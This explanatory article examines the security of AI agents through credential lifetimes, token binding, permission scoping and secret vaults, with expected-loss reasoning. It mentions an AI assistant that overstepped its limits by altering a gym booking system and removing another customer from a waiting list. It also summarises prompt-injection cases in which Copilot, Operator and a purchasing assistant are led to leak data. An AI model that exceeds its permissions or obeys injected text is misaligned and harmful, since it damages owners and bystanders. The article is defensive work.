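# Lowering the value of what AI agents hold instead of guarding access to it

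## What does lowering the value of an agent's holdings mean, and why consider it?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions on someone's behalf. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for, who bears the loss if something goes wrong. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as a loop: the owner states a task in ordinary language, the model calls a tool such as a web browser or an email search, the result goes back into the model, and the model calls another tool until the task is done. A chatbot can draft an email without access to anyone's mailbox, but an agent needs that access to send it. Most useful agents need access of this kind, so they hold things worth stealing.

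Owners can respond to that in two ways. They can guard access, making it less likely that an attacker takes over the agent or steals its keys, for instance by filtering what the agent reads, training the model to ignore suspicious instructions, or defending the network it runs on. They can also lower the value of the agent's holdings, so that an attacker who does get in finds little there. The usual tools for this are access that expires, permissions that cover only the job, a spending cap enforced by a system outside the agent, and data minimization, which means giving the agent only the data its task needs and keeping that data no longer than needed.

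Take a purchasing assistant. Its owner asks it to reorder printer paper, find a cheaper courier, book a train for next month's trade fair. It reads and sends the owner's email, because quotes and receipts arrive there. It pays with the owner's card, and it checks the calendar for delivery and travel dates. A thief who took it over could get:

- from the email account, years of correspondence, invoices and perhaps a scanned passport, plus the password-reset messages that other services send there, plus the ability to write to anyone as the owner;
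- from the card, whatever the thief can buy before somebody stops the payments;
- from the calendar, where the owner will be, with whom, and when the office is empty.

The mailbox is probably the worst of these, although it holds no money, because someone with access to it can reset passwords and get into accounts that had nothing to do with the assistant's work.

### Two routes to a compromise

The assistant gets into these services by presenting credentials. A credential is anything that proves to a service that a request is authorised, such as a password or a key. A token is a credential issued as a string of data, usually with an expiry time and a list of permissions. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, and its lifetime is the time from issue to expiry. For example, the assistant's calendar token might have a scope of "read events, change nothing" and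 a lifetime of one hour. Services usually check the token but not who is presenting it, so a copy works as well as the original.

One way to gain an agent's access is to copy its credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Whoever holds a stolen credential can act under the agent's identity without going through the model, so even thorough training to refuse bad requests can't stop them.

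The other way to exploit an agent's access is prompt injection, which means placing text in what the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven attacks on agent products. In one, an attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot followed the prompt's instructions to look for sensitive information and put it, in disguised characters, into a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the information went to the attacker. In another attack, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub led OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, to a settings page on a different site where the user was already logged in. Operator copied personal details from there and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page. Both attacks used the agent's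 legitimate access and needed no stolen password.

Either event, the theft of a credential or the moment when an agent starts to serve an attacker, counts as a compromise.

In their write-ups, Christodorescu and colleagues blame excess privilege for six of the eleven attacks. They fault the flow of information in all eleven, meaning that text from an untrusted source could direct the agent or that private data could reach a stranger. These are expert judgments made after the fact, not experimental results, but they suggest that narrower permissions would address a good part of the problem and still leave much of it unsolved.

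### The two factors of expected loss

A short formula separates the two strategies. Let *P* be the probability of a compromise over some period, and *L* the owner's loss if one happens. Then

expected loss = *P* × *L*

Guarding access works on *P*. Lowering value works on *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing assistant has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and that a compromise would cost its owner $10,000, with $4,000 from fraudulent card purchases and $6,000 from misuse of the mailbox. The expected loss is $200 a year. A better filter that halves the probability lowers the expected loss to $100. Capping the card at $500 instead reduces the loss from a compromise, *L*, to $6,500 and the expected loss to $130. Doing both lowers it to $65.

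The filter saves $100 a year without the cap and only $65 with it, so each measure is worth less once the other is in place. The best argument for guarding access is that the filter reduces every part of the loss, including the loss from the mailbox, while the cap reduces only the loss from the card. Some of what an agent holds can't be made less valuable, and the only way to reduce the loss from those holdings is to lower *P*.

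Economists had the distinction long before there were agents. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, credit it to Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who wrote about insurance in 1972. Reducing the probability of a loss is "self-protection" (a firewall, say), and reducing its size is "self-insurance" (regular backups). With one letter changed, the expected loss in their model is

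*a* (1 − *H*) × *L* (1 − *s*)

where *a* is the chance that an attack arrives, *H* the level of protection it meets, and *s* the share of the loss that the player has insured away, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first half of the product is *P*. Each player also pays for both kinds of measure, so pushing everything to the maximum is rarely the answer.

In the model, protection (*H*) depends on what everybody in the network does, while self-insurance (*s*) depends only on the player. In the weakest-link version, *H* equals the lowest effort anyone makes. The purchasing assistant's owner is in a similar position. The developer determines how well the assistant's model is trained, and thousands of strangers determine how safe the web pages it reads are, but the owner can ask the bank for a card with a low limit today. That is a good practical reason to begin with *L*, even for someone who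 thinks *P* matters more.

The model takes *a* as given, so attackers arrive at the same rate however little there is to take. If a smaller prize deters attackers, lowering value also reduces *P*, and the formula above understates its benefit. Some measures act on both factors. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of disconnecting a computer from the network. For the assistant, the equivalent would be removing its access to mail from unknown senders, which closes a channel for injected instructions and removes some of the data a thief could read.

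### What the attacker gains and what the owner loses

*L* is the owner's loss, which can differ greatly from the attacker's gain. A thief might sell a stolen mailbox for a few dollars while its owner spends weeks recovering accounts and apologising to customers. The attacker can also gain more than the owner loses. If the bank refunds a fraudulent purchase, the thief keeps the goods and the owner loses an hour on the phone.

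*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates the direct costs of each crime from its indirect costs and from what society spends on defence. Its most lopsided case is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. The botnet earned its operators about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded a billion dollars. Even a third of that spending would be more than a hundred times what the operators earned. The case shows that a crime can cost society far more than it earns the criminals. But the ratio shouldn't be applied to agents, because it measures defence costs spread over everyone with an email address, not the losses of particular victims.

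A measure can deter attackers by reducing what they gain, but it makes a compromise easier for the owner to tolerate only if it also reduces what the owner loses. A spending cap on a card reduces both by roughly the same amount. Making customer records unsellable reduces the attacker's gain, which might discourage a thief, but it doesn't protect against a vandal who deletes them.

### The confused deputy

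Prompt injection is a new form of an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not.

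A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not keep them apart. The fix was to make it use a particular authority for each action. If it had used only the customer's authority to open the debugging file, it would have failed to open the billing records and done no harm.

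The purchasing assistant is in the compiler's position. A seller can't read the owner's mailbox, but the assistant can, and it also reads what the seller writes. The Australian Signals Directorate outlines a similar scenario for a whole organisation, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool the agent uses, and through it modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

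*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, argues that designers probably can't fix the assistant as Hardy fixed the compiler. It was written by David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, the government's technical authority on cyber security. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and got databases to execute them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never treat the input as a command. The separation works because a database processes the two differently.

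A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (here, a fragment of a word, not a credential). A recruiter's system might instruct a model to score a CV and then append the CV. If the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, nothing inside the model marks that text as data. Developers can train the model to prioritize its real instructions, label the outside text, or scan for attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". That leaves reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. To estimate the impact, he proposes assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call and asking what the worst outcome would be. If the owner can't tolerate the risk that remains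 after the safeguards, the job may be a poor fit for a language model.

The argument proves a little less than its most quotable phrase suggests. Without a built-in boundary there can be no guarantee, but a model could still fail very rarely, and David C himself says only that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper fix. Even rare failures matter, because attackers can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests and leaves 1% to exploit. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, an attacker who sends the purchasing assistant a hundred emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and emails cost almost nothing. Real attempts aren't independent, and only tests can show how low the failure rate can go.

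Christodorescu and colleagues add that agents often *should* follow instructions they come across, a difficulty that better training may not remove. Tool documentation, for example, is outside text that has to change what an agent does. If a supplier's page says that orders over 50 boxes go through a different form, the assistant should use that form. Ignoring everything it read would protect the assistant from injection but make it useless for shopping.

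### Older versions of the idea

Limiting what a compromise can reach is an old principle in computing. One of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. They wrote that this primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so the principle is useful even when there is no attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes. It altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Nobody had hijacked the assistant, but a credential that permitted only ordinary bookings would have prevented both actions.

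Saltzer and Schroeder also mention passwords that expire or work only a limited number of times, so that a stolen one is soon useless. Their other example is a military plan, which loses its value to the enemy once the planners learn of the leak and replace it. They were cautious about this second idea because it works only if the owner discovers the leak, and a clever intruder can erase the traces on a computer.

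Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. The permissions the purchasing assistant needs depend on what its owner asks for each time, and when they are chosen, the agent's context may already contain text from strangers.

The stronger claim, that a smaller prize keeps thieves away, entered data security from a different source. *Kill Your Data To Protect It From Cybercriminals* (Kindervag, 2012), a report for the research firm Forrester, said that criminals had worn down the defences around company networks and advised firms to encrypt their data by default. "Devaluing" the data in this way would send criminals to less protected targets. Kindervag said more bluntly in an interview, Dark Reading's *Poisoning The Data Well*, that if no one can sell the data, no one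 will want to steal it. The report's summary offers no evidence for this prediction. Encryption also does less for an agent than for a stored database, because the assistant has to read the owner's mail unencrypted to do its work, and whoever controls the assistant can read it too.

### Both strategies at once

Most real designs combine the two approaches. The Australian guidance recommends injection filters and training against simulated attacks, along with credentials that expire when the job is done and isolation to contain the damage from a failure. In May 2026 the NCSC advised giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, after several incidents with AI models, it urged organisations to add human oversight and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), according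 to the magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. At least one payment protocol goes further and treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

The disagreement is over how much restriction is proportionate and how much usefulness to give up. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule the purchasing assistant couldn't use the card while reading a seller's email. But its job is to compare sellers' offers and then pay for one, so its owner would have to split the work, perhaps between one agent that reads offers and holds no card and another that pays and never sees a seller's text. The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter still and would have organisations use agents only for low-risk,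 non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading rules out an assistant with full access to its owner's mailbox.

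## How short must a credential's life be to help?

An expired credential is useless to a thief. Saltzer and Schroeder worried that replacing a leaked secret works only if its owner notices the leak. Expiry avoids that problem because it happens on schedule. But the credential has to expire before the thief is finished, so the right lifetime depends on how fast thieves work. It also depends on whether the thief has copied a token or taken over an agent that can request more.

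### How an agent gets a token

It is easy to connect the purchasing assistant to a calendar by pasting a permanent key into its settings. Short-lived tokens need a more complex setup, because the assistant has to authenticate repeatedly with no human there to type a password.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common recipe. One of its working groups adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and has since replaced it with a version of its own. According to a summary with the same title, API Evangelist's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft invents no new protocol. It treats an agent as a "workload", a running program with an identity of its own, and combines existing standards. For the assistant and its calendar, the steps would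 go roughly like this:

1. **Proof of identity.** When the assistant starts, the platform that runs it checks which program it is and where it is running. This check is called attestation. The platform then gives the assistant a signed identity document that soon expires.
2. **Exchange.** The assistant presents the document to the issuer and asks for access to the calendar. The issuer checks the signature, checks that the owner has allowed this, and returns a token with a scope and a lifetime.
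3. **Use.** The assistant attaches the token to each request. The calendar service checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time and the scope.
4. **Expiry.** Once the time is up, the service refuses the token.
5. **Renewal.** If the job isn't finished, the assistant repeats the exchange. In many systems it instead presents a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that serves only to obtain new tokens.

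The first step removes the permanent password that an agent may otherwise need to fetch its temporary ones. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, gives the example of Vault, a HashiCorp product that stores secrets and hands them out. Since version 1.21, an agent can exchange its identity document directly for a Vault token, so nobody has to manage a separate password.

Many tokens are self-contained. The service that receives one reads the permissions and expiry time from the token itself and never contacts the issuer. This is fast, but the service will keep accepting a token after the issuer has cancelled it. The token's lifetime is therefore the only dependable limit on how long a stolen copy works.

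### Credentials that never expire

Many credentials have no expiry date, including the ordinary access keys of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, collects such keys from public code, datasets and software packages. On 10 August 2026, it retested 10,616 of them for *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*. All had worked when first found, and 88% still did. The 2,903 working keys whose creation date AWS revealed had a median age of five years, and in 86% of cases the owner had never made a newer key. AWS had restricted 929 of the 7,590 working user keys because it knew they were public, but those keys could still log in.

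GitGuardian keeps retesting the same group of secrets, all of which worked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. These figures are a better measure of how slowly leaked credentials stop working than Truffle Security's, because Truffle Security's keys surfaced at various times over four years, some shortly before the retest. Both companies sell products to fix the problem they measure, and Truffle Security published its figures to coincide with a product launch.

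In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched a crawl of about ten million websites and confirmed 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for 12 months on average. They then emailed the owners. Two weeks later, the number of credentials that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and after 172 days it was 660. Owners were about twice as likely to remove a credential from the page as to cancel it, and removing it doesn't stop existing copies from working.

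Most of these keys probably give access to very little. Among the accounts whose bills Truffle Security could read, median spending in the previous month was three cents, which suggests an abandoned experiment, but nine accounts had spent more than $10,000.

Agents add new places for credentials to leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them working, in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys in these files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 520 "skills", add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, that leaked credentials. In three quarters of them, the credential appeared in logs or printed output, which the agent's software then fed to the model. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that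 leaked live passwords over ten sessions because it kept reading whole configuration files.

### How quickly thieves use what they steal

Researchers measure how quickly thieves use stolen credentials by planting decoys, which give no access and raise an alarm when first used. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a server that posed as AI infrastructure for five days in May 2026 and offered decoy AWS keys to any visitor. In six cases, somebody used a key about 30 to 105 seconds after a visitor collected it. A seventh case took 37 minutes, probably because the thief's system processed stolen keys in batches. The six fast cases were too quick for a person to be involved. In the first, a program on one machine tried 1,139 file addresses in 19 seconds, and a different program on a second machine tested the key within 48 seconds of the theft.

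The study covered one server in one region, and its timings are less certain than they look. Only two of the six planted keys raised an alarm, so several thieves must have held copies of the same key. When a machine that had never visited the server used a key, CyberDesserts had to infer which theft the key came from. In the most certain case, the same machine took a key and used it 74 seconds later.

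A newer experiment avoids this problem by issuing fresh temporary credentials as thieves collect them. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026), a pseudonymous researcher who helps run a small network of decoys, reports that a thief first used the credentials ten seconds after they were issued, on both 29 August and 3 September. The thief's script looked the same both times. It tried to run the cheapest of Amazon's language models, perhaps to check that the credentials were good enough to resell.

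How fast a thief arrives also depends on where the credential leaks. For *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) posted AWS keys on two websites every half hour for about a week. On a code-hosting site, thieves used 82% of the keys, always almost exactly 30 minutes after posting, which was probably how long the site took to list new files in its search results. On a site for sharing snippets of text, thieves tried only 9% of the keys, and they took between 12 and 48 hours. Code-hosting sites have since become more dangerous. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by the firm Cybenari in which somebody used a token leaked on GitHub after 127 seconds and one leaked on npm, a library of JavaScript packages, after 60. But Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a similar test that year by Clutch Security in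 which thieves took a few minutes on GitHub and up to five days on several other sites, and never tried the keys on npm. These results differ too much to rely heavily on any one of them.

Some thieves steal in bulk and sort through the haul later. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login company Okta, examined data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers and that a seller gave away on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. By that day, 164 of the 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services (29%) had not yet expired, compared with 9,213 of 9,829 for Google's (94%). Much of the gap is probably due to how long each provider lets its tokens last. Free samples are likely to be older than the data sold to paying customers, so the delay between theft and use may be longer here than for most thieves.

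### The odds for a given lifetime

Let *T* be a token's lifetime and *D* the time a thief needs between stealing the token and using it. If the token is equally likely to leak at any moment of its life, the time it has left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. The thief succeeds when the time left is longer than *D*, so

probability that the stolen token is usable = 1 − *D*/*T*, or zero if *D* is longer than *T*

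| Time the thief needs | 1-minute token | 5-minute token | 1-hour token | 1-day token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (hrbrmstr) | 83% | 97% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 90 seconds (typical of CyberDesserts) | 0 | 70% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 37 minutes (slowest in CyberDesserts) | 0 | 0 | 38% | 97% |
| 12 hours (fastest on the text-sharing site in Bourke and Grzelak) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A one-hour token stops a thief who tries to use it the next day, but it rarely stops an automated one. If the thief needs 90 seconds to use a stolen token, cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes helps a little, and cutting it to one minute blocks the thief completely. If the thief needs only ten seconds, even one minute is usually too long. Replacing keys every 90 days, a common rule, makes no difference against either thief. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, only 8% of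 organisations replaced more than three quarters of their machine credentials even that often.

The table undersells short lifetimes, though, because it counts a token with one second left the same as a token with an hour left. Averaged over all leaks, including those where the thief comes too late, the time a thief gets is

(*T* − *D*)² / 2*T*

when *T* is longer than *D*. For the ten-second thief, this comes to about 30 minutes with a one-hour token, 2 minutes 20 seconds with a five-minute token, and 21 seconds with a one-minute token. With a permanent key the thief has until somebody cancels it, which may take years. In the CyberDesserts test, strangers were still trying one of the keys 17 hours after the server had gone offline, and any of the lifetimes in the table except the longest would have put an end to that.

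Whether 21 seconds is enough depends on what the thief wants. Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's account takes time to set up and earns money only while it runs. Qualys' *The Sub 10 Minute Cloud Takeover* (2026) describes a campaign, observed by Amazon in November 2025, in which thieves had mining programs running within ten minutes. In another attack that month, covered in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, an intruder went from a stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud account in eight minutes. A five-minute token would have expired partway through, at least until attackers wrote faster scripts. But a payment or a password reset takes a single request. On a decoy server run by Jiminez and described in *22 Seconds to Compromise* (2026), an automated intruder installed its own key and changed the administrator's password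 within 22 seconds of logging in.

A thief can also use a short-lived credential to create access that outlasts it. During the eight-minute attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, the intruder created new access keys for an administrator, which would have kept working after the stolen credential expired. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a general problem. Someone may already have used a token to create another, or to start a job that will run for days without checking the token again, so ending the first token leaves that other access in place. It helps if the token's scope doesn't allow creating credentials.

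The formula also assumes that tokens leak at random moments, but often they don't. The decoys in hrbrmstr's experiment reached the thief as soon as they were issued, so a one-minute token would have worked every time, with 50 seconds left. Most of the leaky skills exposed their credentials while running, when a token is live. If thieves can keep reading the agent's logs, they get a new token at every renewal, and the lifetime hardly matters. A short lifetime helps much more when the thief finds an old backup or log file, because nearly every short-lived token in it will have expired.

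Very short lifetimes also have drawbacks. A one-minute token means 1,440 renewals a day for each service the assistant uses, and if the issuer breaks down, the assistant stops working within a minute. A one-hour lifetime is already short enough to eliminate five-year-old keys and stop most thieves who steal credentials in bulk. Going below an hour helps mainly when the lifetime gets close to a minute, and an owner who needs that much protection has a better option than trying to make the token expire before a thief can use it.

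### Tokens that need a private key

An ordinary token, called a bearer token, works for anyone who has a copy. A sender-constrained token works only for someone who also holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) is the IETF standard for adding this constraint to tokens in OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens.

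DPoP relies on a pair of keys. The assistant signs messages with its private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. When the assistant asks the issuer for a token, it attaches a short signed message, called a proof, that includes the public key. The issuer ties the token to that key. For every later request the assistant signs a new proof, which covers

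- the type of request and the web address it is going to;
- the current time and a unique identifier;
- a hash of the token, which is a kind of fingerprint that fits only that token.

The calendar service checks that the proof was signed with the key the token is tied to, that the address in the proof is its own, and that the proof is recent. A thief who has copied the token out of a log doesn't have the key and can't sign a proof, so the service refuses the request. Stealing a proof along with the token doesn't help much either, because the proof works for only one type of request to one address, it should be good for only seconds or minutes, and a service that remembers proofs' identifiers will reject it the second time.

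For a thief who has only a copy of the token, *D* is now effectively infinite and the token's lifetime no longer matters. This holds only while the private key is out of the thief's reach. Malware will take both if the key sits in a file next to the token, so the key belongs in a hardware chip or similar store that can sign with it but never releases it. Even then, an attacker who briefly gets into the assistant's software can have it sign a batch of proofs dated in the future and copy them for later use. Services can block this by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value they recently issued. Where a service doesn't do that, Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived tokens, because a proof made for one token won't work with the next.

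The owner can't use DPoP unless both the issuer and the service support it. Okta recommends DPoP, along with a related technique that ties browser logins to one device. It says the browser technique is in its early days because every website has to add support for it.

### When the attacker controls the agent

Suppose a seller's email contains an injected instruction and the assistant follows it. The assistant itself fetches the token, signs the proof and sends the request, and when the token expires it gets another. A one-minute lifetime gives no more protection here than a one-year lifetime, because the attack can continue as long as the assistant can renew the token.

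Fett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for DPoP. An attacker who can run code inside the client (the program that holds the token) can produce valid proofs for as long as the client is online. They are describing malicious scripts in web pages. An injected agent is slightly less risky for the owner, since an attacker who works only through text can do only what they can get the model to do, but the credentials don't stop the attacker in either case.

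Stolen refresh tokens cause a milder version of the problem. Okta found that most of the self-contained tokens in its malware data had lifetimes between a few minutes and an hour, but the browsers had obtained them with longer-lived refresh tokens, which malware can also steal. If the assistant stores a one-hour token beside a 90-day refresh token, a thief who takes both has access for 90 days. DPoP can also tie the refresh token to a private key, which probably helps more than tying the one-hour token to one.

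Renewal also needs a limit, and the natural one is the end of the job. The assistant could renew its calendar token only until it has booked the train. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a lasting record of who the agent is and who owns it with short-lived, narrow permissions. It also lists events that should end those permissions early. Software can easily recognise some of these, such as a finished task, a cancelled workflow, the removal of a tool or a change of model. Others, such as an injection or an unusual pattern of requests, must first be detected, so the owner again has to guard access.

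Ending an assistant's access when its job ends limits what one injected email can achieve, provided the attacker's instruction doesn't carry over to the next job. If the assistant keeps notes between jobs and the instruction gets into them, the attacker can also influence the next job, which has fresh tokens.

### Keeping the secret out of the agent

Another design never gives the agent the credential. The agent names the connection it wants to use, such as "calendar", and a separate program adds the credential to the outgoing request. The credential therefore can't appear in anything the agent reads, writes or logs, and an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy it.

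*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such system, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. They ran code where an agent's code would run and searched for the credential in the program's settings, in twelve files where credentials commonly sit, and in the outgoing request as the program saw it. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to check whether the vault would send the credential to an unrelated site. None of these tests exposed the credential. A genuine request to GitHub succeeded, so the other results weren't due to a broken network connection. All 16 probes came out as the researchers had specified in advance.

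One connection failed because the vault sent the key for an economic data service in the request's header, while the service expected it in the web address. The service rejected the request, and no secret leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes and report it as a reminder that a vault can hold a secret safely and still be set up wrongly.

The sixteen hand-picked probes check only that the design works as intended, and the researchers don't claim more for them. Nobody attacked the system, and the researchers didn't test what happens when a website redirects a request elsewhere, whether someone could capture a credential during renewal, or what an attacker could do by compromising the service at the other end. They also ran no prompt injection tests, which they call the most valuable next step. A vault also gathers many agents' secrets in one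 place, which makes it a more attractive target than any single agent.

They did rate eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. These are their own judgments, and the experiment didn't measure them:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
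| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The last row changes least and ends up highest. The exact numbers could easily be different, but the reasoning behind the order is hard to dispute, because a vault changes who can see a credential without changing what it permits. The vault will attach the mail credential to a request to delete the whole mailbox, just as it would to a request to read one receipt.

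## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

To stop a hijacked assistant from deleting the mailbox, the owner has to give it a mail credential that doesn't permit deletion. Permission to delete is easy to leave out because the assistant never needs it to buy paper. Other permissions are harder to leave out because the assistant needs them for its work, even though an attacker can use them too.

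### Five levels of scope

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to read this week's quotes for printer paper and order 20 boxes by email from the cheapest seller. One quote contains hidden text telling the assistant to send last year's invoices to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction and asks the mail service to send the email. A program outside the model, either the mail service or a checkpoint in front of it, can check that request against the assistant's scope at up to five levels. A request's arguments are its details, such as the recipient, and a sub-agent is another agent that the assistant gives part of the job.

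| Level | A narrow setting for this job | The request to send the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The assistant can see the mail tool, but not the card or the calendar | Passes, because it uses the mail tool |
| Actions | Search, read and send, but not delete or change settings | Passes, because the job includes sending an email |
| Resources | Only this week's messages labelled "Quotes" | Fails, because last year's invoices are out of reach |
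| Arguments | Send only to sellers who have quoted, with no attachments | Fails on both the address and the attachment |
| Inheritance | A sub-agent that reads the quotes may search and read, nothing more | Fails if the sub-agent makes it, because it may not send |

Limiting permissions at the resource level protects only the invoices. The agent could still paste this week's quotes into an email to the same address and send it, unless the scope also restricted recipients.

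Many services can't check that much. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary OAuth scope permits a type of action, such as making a transfer, without limiting the amount or the recipient. A newer standard lets a scope include these details, but somebody has to know them when the issuer creates the token. In the paper order, the right recipient is the cheapest seller, which the assistant can identify only by reading the quotes, including the one with the hidden text.

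The right permissions also change from job to job. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, generated tasks for 68,312 agent skills and checked whether each sensitive action was authorised and necessary. In 6,590 skills, about one in ten, at least one action failed that test for some task. One skill was meant to track the user's working sessions and graph them, but it also instructed the agent to send the report to a stranger on Telegram, along with network settings and the computer's command history. Sending a report is fine if the user has asked for it, so a fixed list of permissions for the skill can't determine when sending should be allowed.

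When an agent delegates to sub-agents, each link in the chain of authority from user to tool should pass on no more than it received, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this isn't enough, because agents with harmless permissions can do harm together. For example, if the owner splits the purchasing assistant into one agent that reads offers and another that pays, the first can't use the card but still tells the second which seller to pay. Parisel therefore proposes assessing each agent by its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, and treats any channel between two agents as two-way. The method is theoretical, with a worked example, and is designed to find too many risks rather than too few.

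### What a correct scope stops

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much harm a correct scope prevents once a model has been fooled. The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each one, a model had an ordinary task, such as summarising a file, and came across text containing instructions to do something else, such as delete the file. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each ran every scenario ten times.

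Models often respond differently to the same input. Separate runs with a broad token and a narrow one might therefore have compared a deletion with a harmless read. Hagverdiyev instead recorded the request each model made after reading the injected text, then submitted that same request under four conditions, resetting the files and accounts in between:

- a broad token, valid for the task but with no limit on actions or resources;
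- a scoped token, which listed the permitted actions and resources;
- a scoped token that also required proof of a private key (DPoP);
- a scoped token whose permissions a separate policy program checked.

| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with any scoped token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
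| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The injected text misled the models equally often under all four conditions, since the requests were identical. The broad token let through 1,649 of the 2,054 requests outside the task, and the other 405 failed for other reasons. The scoped tokens let through none of the 2,054 and blocked none of the 2,463 requests that belonged to the task. The policy program made no further difference, and neither did the private key, since these attacks involved no stolen tokens.

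Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the zeros were to be expected. The researcher, who knew each task, set the scopes, and the attacks aimed at actions or resources outside them, which a service that refuses everything not on the list will block. The experiment shows what a scope can do once somebody has got it right, but getting it right is the hard part. The experiment also didn't measure whether the models finished their users' tasks. After a refusal, Hagverdiyev recorded only whether the model next took a permitted action or stopped using tools. Mistral did one of these about 54% of the time, and Qwen3 always did.

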